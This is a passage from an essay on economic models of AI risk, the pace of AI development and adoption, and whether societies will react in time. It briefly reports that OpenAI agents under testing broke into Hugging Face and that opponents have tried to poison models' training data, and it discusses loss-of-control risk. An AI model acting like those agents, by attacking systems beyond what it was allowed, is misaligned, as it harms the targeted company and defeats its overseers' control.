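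The revised *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is usually positive and may easily be high. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), this rate can be finite if rushing makes experiments more dangerous, as in the mixed example above. The model therefore gives a strong reason not to stop all technology for ever, but a much weaker reason to speed up AI in particular.

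### What a delay is worth

If progress slows, people may also learn how to make AI safer in the meantime, a benefit that *b* leaves out. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a developer whose AI poses a risk for as long as it runs (state risk) and a further risk each time it becomes more capable (step risk). Delay alone prolongs the state risk without reducing the step risk, so it is worthwhile only if safety research makes enough progress during that time.

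Gan's scenario begins when AI can do all software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at almost everything. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose judgments the scenario uses, puts the chance of losing control of AI at 75 per cent if development goes at full speed and takes 18 months. A regulator promises to keep the risk below about 1 per cent a month. It also promises that no milestone will arrive more than a year late, so that a rival cannot take the lead.

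Without protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Bringing its hazard down to the ceiling means halving it 5.8 times. If the developer uses all its computers for safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes about 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes, the developer cannot keep both promises under any policy.

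Gan's main solution is for the developer to do only safety research at first and then catch up on capability. The developer's computing power quadruples in a year, so if it starts capability research a year late, it can do the same research with an eighth of its computers instead of half. This frees computers for more safety work. Even if safety research is only just productive enough for this plan to work, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 per cent to 8 per cent.

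But customers would get nothing for the first two years, and a company that owes tens of billions of dollars a year for computing could not survive that without outside money. If research is as productive as the scenario assumes, customers would lose only 4.1 per cent of their five-year value under a cheaper version with 7.5 months of learning.

These precise figures depend on how much a year of alignment research reduces the risk, which nobody knows. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) guesses that it would lower a 50 per cent risk by about one percentage point. In Gan's scenario, a year of research using all of a developer's computers would make a given model about 18 times less dangerous. Some of the difference comes from the amount of research, but the estimates still imply very different policies. A two-year pause would barely help under the first estimate but could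 remove most of the danger under the second. Amodei's claim that today's models make safety research far more productive points towards the second, but Gan notes that it gives no number.

### Waiting while adoption is irreversible

Most of these models concern how fast developers should build more advanced technology. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies how fast the rest of the economy should adopt it, which is closer to the question of whether firms could be trapped. In its model, a new technology grows faster than the old one but may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, some industries that have adopted it cannot switch back to the old one, and the damage they suffer grows with the new technology's power.

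Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one lowers the probability that it is. In one example, the probability starts at 20 per cent, and if a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability has fallen to about 8 per cent, and after 40 to about 3 per cent. The best plan is to start with the industries where a disaster would do least harm and add the others as confidence grows.

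If the old technology grows by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one grows by 3.8 per cent, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Adoption should be slower for a more powerful technology because it would do more damage after a disaster. Its benefits also lie further in the future, so waiting a few years loses a smaller share of them.

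In this model, the only reason for an industry to delay adopting a new technology is that it might not be able to switch back. The formula for when to adopt multiplies the expected loss by the chance of this happening, so if that chance is zero, every industry should adopt as soon as the new technology is better than the old one. A firm that keeps its skilled staff can therefore safely adopt AI earlier than one that lets them go.

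Left alone, firms adopt the technology too early because other people bear part of the damage. A tax can correct this, but a single tax rate for all industries cannot change the order in which they adopt it. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that if the industries that could do the most harm to society are also those where firms themselves risk the least, those industries should be barred from using the technology until it has proved reasonably safe.

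If a disaster would do less damage in an industry than the value of what the technology produces there, the advice changes, and faster growth becomes a reason to adopt sooner. The advice also changes if people learn about harm mainly by using the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger simply as time passes. The economist Joshua Gans (2024), by contrast, finds that learning by use generally favours faster adoption, especially if people can reverse it. Both kinds of learning are plausible for AI. A hospital can't discover how an AI system affects its doctors' skills without using one, but it could try the system in two wards before introducing it in all of them.

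### How much risk is extra income worth?

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. His simplest model concerns how far AI progress goes, not how fast, because the choice is how long to keep using an AI that makes people richer but might kill everyone. In one example, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year at a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction, and a year of life today is worth six times what a person consumes in it.

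The answer turns on *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. If *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption is worth the same. If it is 2, each doubling is worth half as much as the one before. The best choices are:

| *γ* | Years of using AI | Rise in consumption | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

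The first row is the result that Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance (2023) highlights from a talk by Jones. The planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction on the assumption that people value a rise from $1 million to $2 million a year as highly as a rise from $10,000 to $20,000. If people care much less about the second million, they should stop early. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly finds that with *γ* above 1, a planner tolerates very little extinction risk, however much AI speeds up growth.

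In another version of Jones's model, AI also improves life expectancy, and the planner accepts much more risk. Extra income loses value as people get richer, but lives saved by medicine count in the same units as lives lost to AI. The best argument for faster progress is therefore its effect on health rather than on income.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat Jones's model as the *b* = 1 case in the earlier illustration, where each advance carries the same risk however fast it comes. Someone who accepts his model could want to stop AI at a certain level but have no safety reason to care how quickly it gets there.

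### The case that slowing down is the greater danger

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Marc Andreessen claims that people will die if AI is slowed, and calls deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI, but the argument does not depend on his motives. About 60 million people die each year, and an AI that cured a tenth of fatal illnesses would save more people in a year than most wars have killed.

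Effective accelerationism, a movement that began online in 2022, goes further. Its founders, who include the physicist Guillaume Verdon, argue that nature favours systems that capture and use more energy, and that civilization should therefore expand intelligence as fast as it can. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026), which is critical of the movement, lists its other main beliefs: everything good comes from growth, human wants are infinite, and free markets are the best way to organize a technological society.

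Two further arguments do not depend on this philosophy. One is that stagnation is dangerous too. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that returning the world to 1924 would mostly expose it again to the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the past century. Heavy-handed rules can cause stagnation by accident. Gans cites research by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, who found that patents on medical implants fell by 35 per cent when it seemed the law might make more companies liable for faulty implants.

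The other argument is that rivals will not slow down. *AI acceleration*, a newsletter article, warns that an authoritarian government could get superintelligence first and use it to control people permanently. In that case, delay would have trapped humanity as a whole.

The argument about deaths can be tested with simple arithmetic. Suppose AI would end all deaths from ageing the moment it arrived, saving about 40 million people a year, or 0.5 per cent of the world's eight billion. If a year's delay lowered the chance of extinction by more than half a percentage point, it would then save more of the people now alive than would die because of it. The cautious guess of one point per year is above this threshold, though not by much, since other dangers continue during the delay. Delay would be easier to justify if AI's medical benefits were more modest or if future generations were counted.

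Andreessen would reject the calculation because he thinks people who expect AI to decide to kill humans misunderstand what AI is. If the risk of extinction really is close to zero, delay has drawbacks and can barely reduce that risk. Unlike Andreessen, Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that AI could be dangerous, so the dispute with them is about which speed reduces the danger.

The belief that markets should set the pace is harder to defend. O'Neill and colleagues call it blind faith. Markets can set too fast a pace when externalities are large, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. O'Neill and colleagues want rich countries to abandon economic growth as a goal. That would weaken one motive for haste, but governments that care mainly about military power could still race.

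Growiec (2024), in *Existential Risk from Transformative AI*, accepts much of the accelerationists' case. He says that stopping AI research would give up the best possible future, that economic incentives would probably break any ban, and that a friendly superhuman AI would protect people from other dangers. He still recommends slowing AI down and spending far more on safety, because he expects there to be little time to solve the alignment problem. The danger from rivals limits delay but doesn't rule it out; in Gan's scenario, the leading country can delay for about a year.

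### Speeding up protection first

In 2002, Bostrom proposed differential technological development as a position between the two sides. He argued that people should delay dangerous technologies and speed up useful ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. Technologies can then arrive in a safer order even if the overall pace stays the same. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for making new pathogens may do more good than changing the speed of all research.

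Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, popularized the idea in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He calls it d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized or democratic. He wants faster progress on defences against disease, cyberattacks and false information, using tools that do not give one government or company control over everyone else. In a 2025 follow-up, he also left room for delay, suggesting that governments prepare to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two if AI reached a critical point.

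A comment in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggests that society spend a larger share of its resources on safety instead of slowing the economy. General support for science is a less reliable way to reduce risk, because it also brings dangerous discoveries forward. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) estimates that a programme advancing all of science by a year lowers the risk of extinction only if it permanently cuts the yearly risk by about 2 per cent of its current level.

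Protective technology can be hard to tell from dangerous technology. A model that finds software flaws helps the owner fix them, but it also helps a criminal break in. Training models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as safety research, but it also made chatbots useful enough to sell to millions of people. A company can call almost any project defensive, so someone independent has to check the claim.

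To guard against traps, the most useful technologies to speed up would be those that reduce exit costs or reveal harm sooner. These include formats that let a firm take its data and instructions to another supplier, and tests that measure what staff can do without AI. They don't need a scientific breakthrough, and they would be useful whether *b* is 0 or 2. But a supplier gains little by making it easier for customers to leave, so private investment alone will probably produce too few of these technologies.

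## Will societies notice and react in time?

If suppliers gain little from making AI easy to leave, customers, unions and governments will have to insist on it, and they will need to notice the harm while leaving is still practical. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best case that these groups will do both in time. They expect AI to change the world as much as electricity did, but over decades, so that people stay in control and have time to adapt.

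### Fast invention, slow adoption

Their argument begins by separating three stages that people often confuse. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates them with law firms. Creating a new language model is invention, using it to build a legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool en masse is diffusion. Invention can be very fast without speeding up diffusion much, for several reasons:

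- **Mistakes are costly.** Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 kinds of software that predict what people will do, such as commit a crime. Most still use statistical methods that are decades old, because newer ones are harder to check. Epic, a hospital software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.
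- **Organisations change slowly.** Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories around production lines and train workers differently before they saw much benefit.
- **Some lessons require real experience.** The program AlphaZero learned chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because developers had to show that each round of practice on real roads was safe before they could try a larger one.

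Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI without approving its every action. A person who had to approve everything would soon approve without looking, or the firm would lose to a less careful rival. They prefer methods from other kinds of engineering, such as regular audits, automatic shut-offs, reversible actions, and limiting each system's access to what its task requires. They predict that more and more human work will consist of telling AI what to do and checking that it does it, since badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable.

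"AI as Normal Technology" treats races between companies as an old problem that regulation can solve, as it did for steamboats and meatpacking. In self-driving cars, Cruise took more risks than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind.

Radiology supports their view of jobs. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon do better. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, now uses more than 250 AI models but employs 55 per cent more radiologists than it did in 2016.

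However, a technology that is adopted slowly can still become hard to abandon. Electricity spread slowly, and no modern city could now give it up. A firm that dismisses its experienced staff over 20 years will find them as hard to replace as one that dismisses them in two. Narayanan himself, writing with Akash Kapur in July 2026, warned that AI companies' newer products could lock in their business customers (the essay is listed by Narayanan and Kapoor, in *At a glance*). Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore gives good reason to expect time to react, but people would still have to use that time to make sure they could reverse their dependence on AI.

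### What 2026 did to the argument

In October 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an audience of economists and bankers to expect rapid change. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) says that AI is beginning to work at the frontier of science and that "we're in the early stages of the singularity", the point at which AI progress is supposed to transform everything. A month later, in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Lee Vinsel (2026) wrote that people were adopting AI "in the most normal way imaginable". Both could be right, because Clark is talking mainly about invention and Vinsel about adoption.

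*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) offers some support for Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that doing well-defined tasks is not the same as doing a whole job. Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. The study covers only these two cases.

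Other events are harder to reconcile with their view:

- Narayanan and Kapoor say that risks come mainly from deploying AI, so the speed of invention matters less. But the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were still being tested.
- They predicted that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In June, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as good as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This does not refute the prediction, because people often give to charity willingly, but it makes it less secure.
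- They name the European Union's AI Act as one of the rules that slow adoption where mistakes are dangerous. According to The National Law Review, the EU has postponed the act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.
- They leave military AI out of their analysis, and it was the Pentagon that took more than seven months to stop using Claude.

In a talk published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan also says the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AI that improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously but thinks nothing a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. If Anthropic's figures on how much research Claude leads keep rising quickly, they will help show whether such a discontinuity is happening, but not whether he is right about jobs.

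### How much do people and firms use AI?

In the US Census Bureau's survey, the share of firms using AI rose from 18 per cent in November 2025 to 22 per cent in July 2026. The bureau now asks a broader question than it used to, so these figures are not comparable with earlier ones. If adoption follows the S-shaped curve typical of new technologies, half of American firms will use AI by late 2029 and nine in ten by 2035. This is a rough guess from two readings, but it suggests that adoption will take about a decade, which is slower than Clark's audience might fear and faster than electrification.

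Large companies are moving faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. This supports the claim that benefits arrive slowly, but it is less reassuring about control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to hold back when AI does not pay, and these figures suggest that some may not. The companies may be investing early, as factory owners did with electric motors, or they may be adopting agents mainly because their rivals are, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

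Many people use AI, but often only a little. In August 2024 about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, which produces text or images, but workers used it in only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. The same research estimated that AI had raised output per hour by 0.125 to 0.875 per cent, which implies that people produced about a quarter more in the hours when they used it. These figures are from before AI agents became common.

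Habits can also change quickly when a supplier changes the product. Sam Altman said in August 2025 that fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's free users had been using its more capable "reasoning" models on a given day. OpenAI then released GPT-5, which could choose such a model for the user, and the share rose to 7 per cent within days. Users did not have to learn or decide anything, so the usual reasons for slow adoption did not apply.

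National averages can also hide deep reliance on AI in a few places. Suppose AI does 2 per cent of all the work in a country. If every industry has handed over 2 per cent of its work, each could take it back within weeks. But the average would be the same if one industry with 2 per cent of the workers had handed over all its work. If that industry processes payments, every shop in the country depends on AI.

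The Census survey has this weakness too, because it counts a firm where one person drafts emails with AI the same as a bank that uses AI to approve every loan. It also does not measure indirect use. If a bakery that uses no AI has ten suppliers, each with a 22 per cent chance of using it, the chance that at least one does is 92 per cent. Most of those suppliers could probably manage without AI, but the survey does not show which ones could not.

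### Would people really put up with it?

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) examines gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence because institutions stop needing them, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh's account of small harms that build up until a society collapses. Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks such scenarios portray people as too passive. He objects that the feedback in both only makes things worse. He expects societies to correct themselves, much as a thermostat turns the heating off when a room gets too warm, and thinks the scenarios leave out the reasons this might happen.

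The first is conflict. Jedlička imagines "AI-loyalists", whose jobs depend on AI companies, clashing with people who have lost work or freedom because of AI. The second group could be well organised, since many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled. Some opponents of AI have already gone on hunger strike or tried to sabotage AI models by putting misleading material in their training data.

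The second is that countries differ. The EU protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's government controls its companies more tightly, so Jedlička doubts that disempowerment would reach everyone in the same way. This matters for humanity as a whole because a country that adopted AI slowly would keep skills that others had lost, and could show them another way to live. But it would have to withstand the military and economic pressure that makes countries fear falling behind.

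People react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. A forecast that people will soon lose control of AI can have the opposite effect, because those who believe it may act to prevent it. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which such reactions become strong enough to redirect AI's development. Anthropic's six-week training delay may be a small example of acting early, since it did not follow an incident, although a single company made that choice for itself.

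Jedlička points to the Luddites and to the Swing riots that began in 1830, when English farm workers smashed threshing machines. He says such revolts often had only a short-lived direct effect. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, whose history of the Swing riots he cites, thought the Swing riots were unusually effective, because threshing machines did not return on the old scale. In response to the riots, the government hanged 19 people and transported almost 500 to Australia.

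These examples show that people resist, but not that they do so in time. Correction works only if it begins before a technology becomes too hard to abandon, and Jedlička accepts that some harms become visible only once a technology is entrenched, as happened with fossil fuels and the climate. He also warns against survivorship bias. Societies have often escaped technological traps, but that doesn't guarantee they will escape one involving an AI smarter than people.

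The reaction could also do damage. Jedlička says that a failed revolt may strengthen the people in power and delay change for decades, while a successful one may turn violent against AI companies and researchers. Kulveit and colleagues expect automated security forces to prevent any revolution. Jedlička complains that they discuss conflict only in passing, but he does not show that people could defeat such forces.

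It is also hard to predict when a revolt will start. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed why in 1978 with the example of a crowd of 100 people. The first will riot whatever the others do, the second will join if one person is rioting, the third if two are, and so on, until all 100 are rioting. But if the second person is replaced by someone who joins only if two people are rioting, the first person riots alone, although the crowd is almost exactly as angry as before. A quiet public may therefore be close to revolt or far from it.

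### What the reaction has done so far

In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021, and only 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. But 73 per cent were willing to let AI help them at least a little with everyday tasks. This resembles the fourth condition of a trap, in which people see a danger and adopt the technology anyway, although many of them may think their own use is harmless.

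Public attention also comes and goes. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) counts at least one wave of alarm about AI safety a year since a 2023 open letter called for a pause. In September 2026 the causes were the Hugging Face attack and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Sinha thinks talk of "super intelligence" misdirects public concern and hinders good laws.

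Unions and governments have done more than worry. After a strike of almost five months in 2023, Hollywood's screenwriters won a contract under which studios cannot make them use AI or treat AI's output as a writer's work. Texas has paused approvals of data centres, and California has banned employers from leaving a decision to fire someone to AI alone. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish yearly audits for bias. These measures do different things:

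| Measure | Does it slow adoption? | Does it share the gains? | Does it keep a way back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenwriters' contract | Yes, in one industry | Yes, it protects pay and credit | Yes, people keep writing |
| Texas pause | Slightly, if computing costs more | Hardly | No |
| California ban | Slightly | No | Only if managers can overrule the AI |
| New York City audits | Hardly | No | Only if they reveal harm early |

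The screenwriters' contract does the most to prevent a trap, because it keeps skilled people in practice. But few workers have the screenwriters' strong union and power to stop a whole industry. Such a contract also cannot protect newcomers whom no studio hires.

A pause in Texas does not stop companies from building data centres in other states or limit the AI that firms already use. If it made computing scarcer everywhere, firms would have more reason to keep human workers, but one state can have only a small effect on the price of computing.

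Under California's ban, human review could become the empty approval that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. If an AI system recommends 200 dismissals and a manager has one eight-hour day to review them, the manager has less than two and a half minutes for each. To make a real decision, the manager needs more time, access to the worker's record and permission to disagree.

Audits can reveal a harm while it is still easy to correct, if someone carries them out. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in New York City for a 2024 study and found published audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used the automated hiring tools that the city's audit law covers. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so nobody could tell how many were breaking it.

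None of these measures gives most people a share of the income AI generates. Narayanan warns that political backlash will grow if people accept that AI will do much of their work, and he wants his own profession to set clear limits on what it hands over. He tells Mounk in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* that people have "a lot of collective agency" in shaping how AI changes jobs and democracy. The screenwriters' example supports his claim, but so far it is closer to an exception than the norm.

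### Could unrest lead to a ban?

In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred propose using a backlash against automation to win a long-lasting international ban on research into advanced AI, with the aim of preventing human extinction. Other philosophers had suggested using AI accidents for this purpose, but accidents are unpredictable, companies can dismiss small ones as faults they will fix, and a very large one might come too late. Mass unemployment would be harder to dismiss. It could also unite unions in many countries with small businesses that would never join a campaign about AI safety.

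The plan works only if jobs disappear quickly. When they disappear slowly, some workers find new ones, governments calm the rest with small concessions, and people who lose their jobs blame themselves for not learning new skills. This is a serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's optimistic case, which relies on slow change to give people time to react. If Sterri and Skjelbred are right, slow change also makes people less likely to react together.

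Sterri and Skjelbred conclude that people who want a ban might have to support faster automation for a while and oppose measures that soften its effects, such as a basic income. They admit this is ethically dubious but argue it is still better than allowing accidents, because society generally accepts that firms may replace workers with machines. They acknowledge that mass unemployment could bring authoritarian governments to power, make war more likely and leave more skilled people willing to misuse AI. The plan could also fail if the public learned of it, since workers would not trust campaigners who had helped to put them out of work.

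Another objection is that dangerous AI may arrive before the unemployment does. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that investors will not pay for more capable models unless earlier ones make money, so they expect firms to automate many jobs first. But in 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked another company while American researchers were still reporting no widespread loss of jobs, and investors kept paying for more capable models.

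A ban would also leave much of the trap in place. Sterri and Skjelbred suggest freezing AI at a level where it can no longer threaten people's jobs, but under their plan it would already have replaced a great many workers. Firms could keep using the models they had, and people who had lost their skills would not get them back. To restore the lost jobs, governments would have to limit the use of existing AI, and the firms that relied on it would have strong reasons to resist.
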